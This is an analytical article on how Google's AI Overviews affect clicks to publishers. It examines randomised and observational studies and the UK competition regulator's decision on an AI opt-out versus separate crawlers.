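One of the researchers' own results counts against the idea that blocking Google-Extended causes Overviews to cite a site less. On questions about American politicians, Overviews cited the New York Times more often than ordinary Search did, although the Times blocks Google-Extended. A general penalty for blocking should have reduced the Times's citations there too. A weaker causal link remains possible, since the block keeps a site out of the training data for Gemini models, and a model trained on less of a site's content might select its pages less often. Still, this evidence is too weak to support the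 researchers' suggestion that publishers "may need to rethink" their blocks. The correlation is also of little use in judging the new opt-out, which is designed to remove a site from AI answers.

### The value of a mention without a click

People click the links inside an AI summary about 1% of the time, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Most of the value of appearing in the answer would therefore have to come from people who see the site's name but don't click the link.

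LeRoy calls this kind of influence "content assists". He described a client whose articles influence customers months before they buy, so a report that credits only the last click badly understates the articles' value. Similarly, a customer might first see a brand in an Overview, return through an ordinary search and then buy through an advertisement. Berry compared repeated mentions to word of mouth. Her colleague Abby Fields said the agency had seen many businesses lose traffic while their visibility and revenue rose sharply, but she gave no figures, and revenue can rise for many other reasons.

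The theory makes sense for a company that sells something. Suppose a firm that installs gas boilers appears in 10,000 Overviews, and one reader in 2,000 later phones and buys a boiler on which the firm makes £500. Those five sales earn it £2,500, and Google may not have recorded any clicks. Now suppose a news site appears in 10,000 Overviews and 1% of readers click. If it earns £20 from advertising per thousand visits, it makes £2. The other 9,900 readers may think well of the site, but it earns no advertising money from them. These numbers are invented, and the firm's sales rate could easily be ten times lower, but the gap would still be large.

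Priority Pixels' *Why Most UK B2B Brands Shouldn't Take Google's New AI Opt-Out* makes the same distinction. The agency calls opting out "self-harm" for most firms that sell to other businesses, but accepts that news publishers have their own reasons to do it, tied to how they earn revenue. Subscription publishers are somewhere in between, because a mention in an AI answer might prompt a lapsed reader to return, or the summary might give readers what they would otherwise have paid for.

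Even a shop that is cited in an AI answer may go unseen. Overviews in the study by Grossman and colleagues had about nine sources on average, but Google displayed only three automatically. To see the others, users had to press a "Show all" button or open a link icon. An average cited page is therefore more likely to be hidden than visible, unless the text of the answer names the business. The sources also change from one search to the next, which led the researchers to doubt how reliably anyone can optimise a site for AI answers, a service that firms like Noble sell.

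Jamie McKaye's *GEO and AEO* advises owners to check how often their sites appear in AI Overviews, because most sites do not appear at meaningful volume and their loss from opting out would be "theoretical". Google's new reports can help with that check, but they count impressions without clicks. The consultant Glenn Gabe responded, "No click data. NOT Awesome", according to Search Engine Journal. LeRoy replied to such complaints that waiting for perfect data had never been a winning strategy. That may be fair advice for owners already inclined to stay, but those still deciding need to know what the appearances are worth.

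A mention in an AI Overview can also harm a business if it contains errors. Lace Llanora, another of the WebFX specialists, was more interested in letting businesses correct those errors. A hotel whose price Google misstates might prefer a correction to either staying in AI answers with the wrong price or opting out.

Supporters of staying can point to figures from Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026). Seer, a marketing agency, tracked 53 brands in searches where people wanted information. Brands cited in an AI Overview got about 20,700 clicks on their unpaid listings per million impressions, compared with about 9,400 for brands left out of one and 33,500 where Google showed no Overview. A site that opts out cannot reach that last figure, because the Overview stays. But its clicks would not necessarily fall from 20,700 to 9,400, because brands that Google cites probably suit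 the query better and rank higher, and would have drawn more clicks anyway. Seer also labelled each query by its most recent results page and applied that label to all earlier months, so some brands counted as cited in January 2025 may not have been.

The closest thing to a causal test of how mentions in AI answers affect traffic is a study concerning chatbots. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines news publishers that blocked AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. It compares the change in each publisher's traffic after its block with the change at publishers that had not blocked yet or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. Some of the lost visits could have come from the crawlers themselves, so Zhao and Berman also looked at a panel of American households, where visits fell by a similar amount, though the estimate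 was less precise.

Chatbots sent publishers few readers in that period, so lost referrals could explain only a little of the fall. Zhao and Berman think most of it came from reduced brand exposure, as people saw the publisher's name in fewer answers and later visited its site less often. If that is right, an unclicked mention has some value even to a newspaper, contrary to the simple arithmetic above. Six weeks seems very quick for such an effect, though, because chatbots in 2023 answered largely from text that their developers had already collected, which a new line in robots.txt could not remove. Publishers that chose to block may also have been heading for worse traffic for other reasons. The comparison can rule this out only if traffic to the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

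Many news publishers block the crawlers that retrieve pages for AI answers, accepting the risk that chatbots won't cite them. Southern noted in January that, by BuzzStream's count, 71% of leading news sites did so. But Zhao and Berman saw some publishers lift their blocks during 2024. Their main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so it can't be used to estimate how much a publisher would lose by leaving an answer that appears above its own link.

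## What experiments show about clicks

When Google puts an AI Overview on a results page, other websites get over a third fewer clicks from that search. The best evidence is a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in the United States in January and February 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They removed the whole Overview for some users and compared them with users who still had it, whereas a site that opts out removes only its own pages from the Overview.

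### The browser experiment

Google has run a trial of this kind on its own users, but the CMA redacted the result. Agarwal and Sen, who work at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, could not change what Google sends out, so they built a Chrome extension that could alter the results page as it loaded. The extension also recorded people's searches and clicks.

They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Volunteers had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked that they had been browsing normally, with at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different sites and 10 active days in the previous 20. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 reached the final sample, PPC Land reported. The researchers excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google. *AI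 Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), their registration of the trial, gives a planned sample of about 1,500 participants.

The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the remaining results up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behaviour to suit the experiment.

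The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of them triggered an Overview. When the extension hid an Overview, it still recorded that Google had produced one, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. They counted organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites.

| | Overview left in place | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
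| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no organic click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews cut organic clicks by 38% and made a search 33% more likely to end without one. As a check on the method, the lower half of the table covers pages where the extension changed nothing. The small differences between the groups there could be due to chance. According to PPC Land, a June revision of the paper raised the two estimates to 39.8% and 34.5%.

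People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. The control group averaged about 98 searches and 51 organic clicks per person over the two weeks. People without Overviews made about as many searches, but averaged 7.6 more organic clicks per person on searches that would otherwise have shown one. By that measure, Overviews removed about 13% of organic clicks from Google across all searches, including those that never had an Overview. Ad clicks did not change measurably, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

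Almost all of the loss occurred on pages where the Overview was at the very top, where Google placed more than 80% of them. On those pages the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview. An Overview lower down made no measurable difference. Google chooses the position, so searches with an Overview at the top may differ in other ways from those with one lower down. Still, the sites with the best rankings seem to have lost the most.

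The effect was also clearest in searches for information, which made up 71% of all searches. PPC Land reported that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches.

Two weeks is a short time, and people may later learn to scroll past Overviews or come to rely on them more. Sen told Eric Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. The researchers then swapped the two main groups, so that people who had been seeing Overviews lost them and the others got them back. The results were consistent with those of the first two weeks. This makes it less likely that the original groups just happened to differ, but it doesn't show how habits will change over years.

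The participants also clicked more than most people do. About 40% of searches in the control group led to an outside website. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports 31.1% for Google queries in a much larger panel of American desktop users between October 2024 and July 2025. The search analysts SparkToro estimated that as much as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The 38% fall may hold for other users, but they probably start from fewer clicks. The experiment did not cover phones.

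### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google responds to figures like these by saying that the remaining clicks are better. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, called them "higher-quality clicks" in 2025, PPC Land reported. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has claimed that links in Overviews bring more traffic than links outside them. Neither claim came with figures, and Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* pointed this out about Pichai's.

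In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people pressed the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of the three differed meaningfully between people who saw Overviews and people for whom the extension hid them. If Overviews mostly removed careless clicks, the remaining clicks would have looked better on average. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of visitors from pages with an Overview left the site almost at once. If all the lost clicks would have been of that kind, hiding the Overview would have raised the share of quick exits to about 50%.

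A site that earns its money from advertising can therefore value a lost click about as much as one it still gets. A shop can be less sure, because the researchers could not see purchases. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring a later outcome, such as sales, or using samples large enough to isolate people who click inside the Overview. The experiment recorded too few of those people to support many conclusions about them as a separate group. Its results are evidence against the general claim that clicks from pages with an Overview are better, but they don't show whether the links inside the Overview bring better customers.

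Users did not seem to miss the Overviews. At the end of the two weeks, people in both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people read an Overview because it is in the best position on the page, and are just as content with links when it isn't there. He accepted that people might forget a small convenience by the time they answered a survey. But people sent to AI Mode gave scores about a point lower, so the survey could detect a strong reaction. If so many sites opted out that Google stopped showing Overviews on some subjects, most users would probably not object much.

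### The AI Mode group

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all its searches. About 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60% for the control group. This is much weaker evidence than the result for Overviews, because many of the 295 people dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who remained presumably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so they may have differed from the control group even though people were assigned at random.

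The researchers also counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search and added up its clicks. This makes AI Mode's clicks per search look higher than if they had counted each question separately. But the participants had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website, and people who choose AI Mode may behave differently.

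Shi and colleagues found a much larger gap for ChatGPT, where 5.4% of sessions led to an outside website. Many of those sessions involved no web search, so the figure is weak evidence of how AI Mode would perform.

### Wikipedia, Pew and other estimates

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate a much smaller effect on English Wikipedia, with Overviews cutting visits from search engines by about 5%. Google introduced Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but had not yet done so in Germany or France, so they compared monthly visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions, and about 530,000 with the French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

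In the German comparison, the average English article went from 4,222 search visits a month before the change to 3,559 afterwards, keeping 84.3% of its traffic. The average German version went from 624 to 557, keeping 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, a relative fall of 5.45%. The same calculation with French articles gives 4.82%. Traffic was falling in all three languages, so the researchers attributed only the extra English fall to Overviews. They put the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

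The method assumes that nothing else reduced English traffic more than German or French traffic after May 2024. If chatbot use grew faster in America, for instance, the effect of Overviews would look larger than it was. The Wikipedia study covers far more visits than the browser experiment, but it can't rule out other causes as the experiment can.

The two studies' results are much closer than the headline figures of 38% and 5% suggest, because most of the gap comes from what each figure is a percentage of. The 38% applies only to searches that triggered an Overview. The Wikipedia figure covers all visits from search engines, including those after searches with no Overview, from other search engines, and by readers in countries where Google had not yet introduced the feature. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss came from American readers,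 it would amount to between 12% and 14% of their visits, close to the 13% of all organic clicks lost in the browser experiment. The match is partly luck, because Google extended Overviews to other countries during 2024 and has changed how often it shows them since.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* attributes a figure of 15% for Wikipedia to the same researchers, but their October 2026 version has the lower estimates.

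Wikipedia may not be typical either. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan contrast it with Reddit, where other researchers found that both comments and commenters increased after exposure to Overviews. Reddit doesn't usually rank at the top of the ordinary results, but Google's Overviews cite it often. A site like that has fewer ordinary clicks to lose and more to gain from links in Overviews.

Before 2026, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center, which analysed the browsing of a panel of Americans in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for about 18% of their searches. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a later paper on the panel data, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to other pages. Fortune (2025) reported that they closed the page and went no further on just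 over a quarter of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

Google dismissed the Pew study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The study did have weaknesses. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after people had made their searches, so some pages may have differed from what the user saw. They also compared searches that triggered an Overview with different searches that didn't, and the first group might have drawn fewer clicks anyway. The browser experiment suggests this second problem was small. When the Overview was hidden, searches that would have shown one drew 0.61 clicks each, almost as many as the 0.63 to 0.66 for searches that never triggered one.

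Studies of top-ranked pages tend to find larger losses. PPC Land reported that the software company Ahrefs put the reduction in clicks to such pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. In the experiment, the first result lost about 48% of its clicks when an Overview was at the top. The Ahrefs figures are therefore plausible for that position, but they would exaggerate the loss to websites in general.

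Publishers report smaller falls, probably because their figures include searches without an Overview. American premium publishers surveyed by their trade association, Digital Content Next, reported a median fall of 10% in Google Search referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The Professional Publishers Association, which represents British magazines, told the CMA that many brands' click-through rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year while their rankings stayed stable, Digiday reported. Both groups want regulators to act, and neither could separate the effect of Overviews from that of other changes to Search. But their figures are in the range one would expect from the experiment.

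### One site leaving compared with all sites leaving

All of these researchers compared search results pages that had an Overview with pages that did not. Opting out doesn't change which kind a site's readers see.

At the rates in the experiment, people who make 10,000 searches that each trigger an Overview click organic links 3,800 times if the Overview appears and 6,100 times if it doesn't, so websites lose 2,300 clicks. The 3,800 includes clicks on links inside the Overview, because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page. In a later article for ProMarket, they estimated that links inside Overviews get about 8% of all clicks. That would be about 300 of the 3,800, leaving ordinary links with about 3,500 clicks, 2,600 fewer than they get without an Overview.

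A site that ranks first for all 10,000 searches would get about 1,200 clicks on that result with an Overview at the top of the page, and about 2,300 without one. Suppose the site also gets 60 of the 300 clicks on links inside the Overview, and that 20 of those 60 people would click its ordinary link instead if it opted out. The 60 and the 20 are invented for illustration, and the other numbers come from the experiment.

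| What people see | Clicks to all sites | Clicks to the first-ranked site |
|---|---|---|
| An Overview that cites the site | 3,800 | 1,260 |
| An Overview without the site | about 3,800 | 1,220 |
| No Overview | 6,100 | 2,300 |

The site would lose 40 clicks if it alone opted out, but would gain 1,040 if the Overview disappeared. It can decide to opt out, but whether the Overview disappears depends on Google and on what other sites do.

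A site that opts out alone loses little, and slightly different assumptions would turn that loss into a gain. It gives up 60 clicks from inside the Overview, while the Overview takes 1,100 clicks away from its ordinary link. If the answer became so much worse without the site that the site won back one in eighteen of those lost clicks, it would break even. A publisher of laboratory tests might manage that, but a generic travel guide almost certainly would not.

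If the 8% refers to all clicks in the experiment, including those from searches without an Overview, links inside Overviews would account for closer to 1,000 of the 3,800 clicks, and the site's loss would be about three times as large. Other sites have more to lose. Shepard's 28-day test put the AI features' share of one site's Google clicks at about 21%, compared with about 5% in this example. A site that Google cites in an Overview but does not list on the first page has almost no ordinary clicks to offset the loss.

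If so many sites opted out that Google could no longer produce an Overview, most of the 2,300 lost clicks could return. Users in the experiment went back to clicking when the Overview was gone, and didn't complain. But the extension left an ordinary list of links, while Google might fill the space with something else, such as a long extract from a site that had stayed. The returning clicks would also be spread across all the sites in the results, including those that hadn't opted out.

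How many clicks a publisher could lose also depends on the subject. Multiplying the number of searches by the share that trigger an Overview, and by 0.23, gives a rough estimate of the clicks lost. In March and April 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* recorded Overviews for 13.7% of trending queries, but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Per 10,000 searches, that would mean about 315 lost clicks for trending queries overall and about 1,490 for questions. The estimate assumes that an Overview has the same effect on every kind of search, which is probably not quite true. Even so, a site that explains things probably has several times as much traffic at risk as one that covers breaking news.

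Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would restore publishers' traffic. People in their experiment still made 38 organic clicks per 100 searches that showed an Overview, so the two go too far when they write that a publisher "is unlikely to receive any traffic" while Overviews appear, whether or not it opts out. They are right on the narrower point that the answer itself causes the loss. They would rather see Google make source links more prominent. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could move the Overview down the page or show it only to people who ask for it, but he did not expect Google to do either without regulation.

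### News publishers that blocked AI crawlers

No one has yet run a randomised trial in which sites, rather than users, leave Google's AI answers. In the closest substitute, Zhao and Berman found that visits to large news publishers fell by about 7% after the publishers blocked AI crawlers. Their main sample was 30 big news sites, 24 of which blocked at least one AI crawler at some point.

Zhao and Berman found little sign that publishers blocked AI crawlers because they were already losing readers. Traffic at blocking and non-blocking publishers had moved together in the weeks before a block, and a recent fall in visits did not predict blocking. When they replaced the real blocking dates with random ones, the effect disappeared. They also compared each site's robots.txt files from the months before and after the block, and 19 of the 24 sites had changed only their rules for AI crawlers.

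They then extended the analysis to 500 news publishers and divided them by traffic. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Publisher's traffic rank | Estimated change in visits after blocking | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| 51 to 100 | −3.4% | −13.2% to +7.5% |
| 101 to 500 | +1.7% | −9.3% to +13.9% |

The ranges overlap so much that blocking could have the same effect in all three groups, even though the results seem to show harm to famous publishers and none to small ones. Traffic estimates for small sites are also less accurate, and even for the top 50, the range just includes zero. If well-known newspapers do lose more, it might be because chatbots had been mentioning them more often. The effect may also be temporary, because after about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish it from no change.

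The study is only a partial guide to Google's opt-out. The publishers in it were withdrawing from chatbots, which didn't list links below their answers. A reader who sees an Overview that leaves out the Guardian may still see the Guardian's link further down the page, so the damage to its name could be smaller. But Overviews now reach far more people than chatbots did in 2023, so being left out of them could do more harm. The study gives some reason to expect that a large publisher will lose visits if it withdraws from AI answers, but it can't show how many.

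The blocks also had little to do with Google Search, because none of the 24 publishers changed its rules for Googlebot when it blocked the AI crawlers.

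## Publishers' demand for a separate AI crawler

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for both ordinary search results and AI answers. A newspaper therefore can't block Google's AI the way it can block OpenAI's crawler, which doesn't affect its place in Google Search. Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers, so that a site could allow one and block the other. The CMA rejected the idea in January and again in its final decision in June. Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out* called the January proposals "a small win for publishers", but the first objection it reported was the lack of separate crawlers.

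### One crawler or two

Owen Meredith, then chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, told Digiday that the opt-out was a "behavioral remedy" and that separate crawlers would be a "structural remedy". A behavioural remedy tells a company how to act. Under the opt-out, Google would still collect each page once but would have to keep opted-out sites' pages out of its AI answers. A structural remedy changes how the company is set up, so that less depends on its good conduct. In other competition cases it can mean selling part of the business, but here Google would use one crawler for Search and at least one more for AI.

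Suppose a magazine publishes a page of dishwasher test results. With a single crawler, Googlebot requests the page, the magazine's server sends it and logs the visit, and Google stores a copy. If the magazine has opted out, Google's systems must attach that choice to the copy and skip it when they gather material for an AI answer. This happens on Google's computers, where the magazine can't see it. The magazine's log shows that Googlebot came, but the entry looks the same whether Google wanted the page for its list of links, for an AI answer or for both.

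With separate crawlers, Google requests the page under two different names, and the magazine's server sends it to the search crawler and blocks the AI crawler. Blocking at the server is more reliable than a line in robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore, and the server's log records how often the AI crawler tried. But Google still gets a complete copy through the search crawler, and the magazine can't see whether Google passes that copy to its AI systems.

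| What the magazine can do | One crawler and an opt-out | Separate crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| See when Google collected the page | Yes | Yes |
| See whether Google collected it for AI | No | Yes, if Google labels its crawlers accurately |
| Refuse the AI crawler and stay in Search | No | Yes |
| Check that Google keeps the search copy out of its AI | No | No |

The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) notes that separate crawlers would be less of a structural remedy than the name suggests, because further rules would be needed to stop Google from recombining what the different crawlers had collected. Jason Kint, chief executive of the American publishers' group Digital Content Next, may have had the same problem in mind when he told Digiday that regulators should keep open the option of separating Google's crawlers "and the data they each collect". Separating the data as well would be much more demanding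 than adding a second crawler.

Under either arrangement, the magazine could run a crude test by adding an invented dishwasher to its page and then asking Google about it. If an AI Overview described the machine, Google would almost certainly have used the page. But the magazine would probably not want to publish a false result, since it sells reliable ones. The test would also be much worse at detecting training, because one page is a tiny part of the training material.

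### The grounds for distrust

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, told Digiday that Google could separate its crawlers "by tomorrow" if it wanted to. He thought it kept a single crawler because this gave it an advantage over OpenAI and others. He expected Google to delay, and then to carry out any firm rule in "the most ham-fisted way". Kint argued that Google's losses in competition cases around the world showed it repeatedly using data from one monopoly to strengthen another. Iacob Gammeltoft, senior policy manager at the trade body News Media Europe, accused Google of generally disregarding publishers' opt-outs across Europe and using their content even when it was behind a paywall.

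Digiday supported Bannister's claim by describing a 2024 document in which Google had supposedly planned how to separate its crawler. The Google document made public in the American search monopoly case is instead about which controls to offer publishers. According to the CMA, it is dated 12 April 2024 and titled "Search (including SGE) Publisher Controls", SGE being the earlier name for AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) reproduces a slide on how "granular" the controls on Search should be, with six options ranging from doing nothing new to letting sites opt out of AI Overviews alone. The slide doesn't show that Google could easily run a second crawler.

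Google had considered an opt-out 21 months before it said it was "exploring" one. According to Bloomberg's report, reprinted as NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search*, Google had a "hard red line" that any publisher appearing in search results must also supply its AI features. Its stated reason was that giving publishers a choice would make training AI models in Search too complicated. In slides printed in Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, Google told staff to "silently update" with "no public announcement". It also told them to explain that the nosnippet tag covered more than the display of text, but added, "Do not say this opts them out of training".

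Google replied that the document was an early draft and not a final decision, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google's AI search policy leaves publishers in a bind, court papers show*. The reply is less persuasive because Google introduced AI Overviews to American users the following month without a separate opt-out. The document is good evidence that Google won't voluntarily offer publishers much choice, but much weaker evidence that it would break a binding rule, because no such rule existed in 2024.

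In the same case, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, testified on 2 May 2025 that the training opt-out covered only DeepMind's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025). Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Justice Department, asked whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train the model on data that publishers had opted out. Collins replied "Correct", specifying that this was for use in search, according to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out*.

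This doesn't prove Gammeltoft's accusation, because Google seems to have honoured the setting, Google-Extended, as it had defined it. DeepMind had removed 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from its training data because of opt-outs, according to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt outs*. But Google's definition didn't cover the division that worried publishers most. Digiday printed no example of Google breaking an opt-out that did apply, and Gammeltoft may have been describing this gap in coverage. A publisher who sees its work in an AI answer after opting out can't easily tell whether the opt-out failed or never covered that use.

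A second crawler would not necessarily have let publishers refuse AI training within Search. Google could have said that the AI crawler served DeepMind and still let its search division train on content collected by the search crawler. The direct remedy is a rule that lists the uses a publisher can refuse, and the CMA extended its final rule to cover training and fine-tuning within Search.

### What publishers asked for

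The CMA lists ten respondents to its consultation who said that improved controls were not an effective remedy compared with separate crawlers. They include the BBC, Guardian Media Group, the Daily Mail's owner DMG Media, and several trade bodies. *Google Agrees to Give Publishers an AI Overview Opt-Out, but Concerns Remain* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) quotes the BBC as wanting "at least the opportunity to monitor the activity of Google's various crawlers". DMG Media asked the regulator to consider separate crawlers for search, grounding, fine-tuning and training. It expected this to give it real-time data on access to its pages and make it less dependent on the CMA's monitoring. Guardian Media Group also wanted real-time information and disputed the arguments about cost. In the United States, the News/Media Alliance recommended splitting up Googlebot instead of relying only on controls designed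 by Google.

Meredith's organisation, the News Media Association, is not among the ten. In its first statement on the proposals, it urged the CMA to consider "full physical separation of crawlers", InPublishing reported. By February, it recognised that the CMA had to keep its rules proportionate, and it asked for separate crawlers only as a backstop. It said the CMA should move to separation quickly if Google failed to comply, or complied in a way that gave publishers no real choice, and should say so in the rule. News Media Europe (2026) took almost the same position.

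In the meantime, the News Media Association wanted an independent audit every six months, by experts whom the CMA would choose and Google would pay. It described this as a compromise that would burden Google much less than separate crawlers. The audits could become narrower over time if Google complied. The association also wanted the rule to take effect in three months instead of six, since Google already had most of the systems it would need.

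Several of its other requests dealt with ways that opted-out content could still be taken even if Google used a second crawler. Google might obtain an opted-out article from an open-source dataset, or through another of its services, such as Google Ads or YouTube. Other companies might copy the article's text from Google's results pages. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, objected that crawling was only one of five ways the CMA had identified in which Google gathers publishers' content. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, the final rule still covers only content collected by Googlebot or another crawler that Google uses for general search, although it keeps the draft's ban on getting round an opt-out.

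Fewer people reached these views independently than the number of responses suggests. The Financial Times told the CMA that "bundled or imprecise controls would significantly weaken" its position, in the same words as the News Media Association, to which it belongs. News Media Europe's arguments follow the association's so closely that the two groups probably conferred. This is normal in lobbying, but it means the responses are better read as one well-organised case than as ten separate findings.

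Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for site owners, also has a commercial interest. It sells tools for blocking crawlers, and a separate Google AI crawler would give its customers another one to block. In January, its employees Palmieri and Hufnagel called separation "the only path to a fair Internet" in *Google's AI advantage*. But the CMA notes that Cloudflare's response accepted that well-developed controls could still help publishers. Microsoft told the CMA that requiring separation would be disproportionate. The requirement would burden Google, its rival in search, but Microsoft also runs a search engine with AI answers and may not have wanted a precedent.

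### Google's case

Google told the CMA that separate crawlers would be an "extreme structural remedy" that would be costly, cause major disruption to Search and bring no tangible benefit to consumers. In January, it had publicly asked only that any control be simple for site owners and not fragment Search.

The argument about simplicity has some merit. The News Media Association itself worried that small publishers might lack the skill to manage robots.txt files and page tags, and it asked Google to provide a tool in Search Console. A single switch there would suit a local paper with no technical staff. But many sites already give separate instructions to a dozen AI crawlers, and one more would add little work.

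Google told the CMA that letting publishers opt out page by page could confuse users and make their experience inconsistent. This concern about fragmentation is a weaker objection to separate crawlers specifically. Any such confusion would come from pages missing from the AI answers, and users would notice the same gaps whether a publisher had blocked a crawler or changed a setting.

On 18 March, Google (2026) published a short response to the consultation, saying it was "developing further updates to our controls" for sites that wanted to leave its AI search features. In January it had said only that it was "exploring" them. The post gave no date and did not mention crawlers, but Google had made a real commitment before the CMA had made a final decision.

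Google's plan also helped its case against separate crawlers. The CMA treated the announcement as a sign that an opt-out was unlikely to be very burdensome to build. The regulator has to prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective rules, so this made it harder to justify requiring a separate crawler. Google may have announced the plan because it saw that a rule was coming, but agreeing to the milder remedy was still a sensible way to avoid the harsher one.

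### The cost of a second crawler

Google estimated that separate crawlers would cost it more than £150 million a year, according to the CMA. This figure includes building a second index, moving data into it, controlling which products could read it, and paying for operation and storage. Google added the cost of retraining its models on the separately collected data and of the other work its engineers would have to put aside. It warned that it could not forecast any of these costs with much confidence.

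For a company of Google's size, £150 million is not much. PPC Land (2026) reports revenue of $102.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, the direct cost would be about 0.05% of annual revenue.

The CMA made its own estimate of what a separate Google AI crawler would cost websites and the companies that host them. OpenAI's crawlers operated at roughly 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025, so the CMA assumed that the new crawler would add 30% to Google's crawling. Google's index holds about 100 million gigabytes, which gives roughly 30 million extra gigabytes a month. At $0.12 per gigabyte, this comes to about $43 million a year. The CMA converted this to pounds, assumed no extra cost in the first year and discounted the later years, which gave about £25 million a year. Its upper estimate, which assumed twice as much data, was £50 million.

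Google's index contains hundreds of billions of pages, so even £50 million would come to less than a twentieth of a penny per page. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group told the CMA that a separate crawler would not materially increase the load on their servers. The CMA replied that small costs per publisher add up across the whole index. But sites that refused the AI crawler would avoid most of the extra load. The cost would fall mainly on sites that wanted to stay in the AI answers and so would gain nothing from the change.

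Some publishers argued that Google already runs several crawlers and could therefore manage another. The CMA thought this was a poor comparison. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made up 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3% together. None of these smaller crawlers has to cover the whole web for every kind of content. This difference makes Bannister's "by tomorrow" claim hard to believe, although he is probably right that Google's incentives matter more than its technical ability.

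Publishers' demand for separate crawlers would have failed even if the crawlers had cost half as much, because publishers would still have needed to show that an opt-out would not work as well as a separate crawler.

The CMA gave two main answers to that question. First, publishers did not need to see what Google crawled for each purpose, because the rule would already make Google report how their content performed in AI answers. Second, under either remedy someone would have to monitor Google's internal systems to check that pages collected for Search did not end up in its AI. The second answer seems right, because Google would still hold the search crawler's copy of the dishwasher page.

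The first answer is more open to doubt. A publisher that saw an AI crawler return to one page every few minutes would learn that Google valued that page highly, even if few users saw it in an answer. This could help the publisher negotiate payment, and DMG Media and the BBC seem to have had such uses in mind. The CMA denied that publishers needed the information to make a meaningful choice, but did not deny that it would be useful.

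### Audits and fines

If an opt-out is as good as separate crawlers only when someone monitors Google, the monitoring has to be good. In January, the CMA proposed an independent audit before it relied on Google's own reports. The auditors would have used adversarial testing, trying to make opted-out content appear in AI answers. The CMA recognised that this would cost more than an internal audit, but thought it was valuable because lack of trust in Google was one of the main problems it was trying to solve.

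Google called the audit inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA dropped it from the final decision. Publishers had asked for an audit every six months. Instead, Google must submit a plan within a month and report on its own compliance. The reports are due every six months in the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA can still demand information, order a report from an outside expert or open an investigation if it has concerns.

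Publishers can complain if they see their links in an AI Overview after opting out, but they can't see Google's training data or the text that its systems retrieve. Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association, told Digiday that her members wanted an "auditable system" so that they could check for themselves. The CMA can look inside Google, but dropping the audit removed the only planned outside check that didn't first need a reason.

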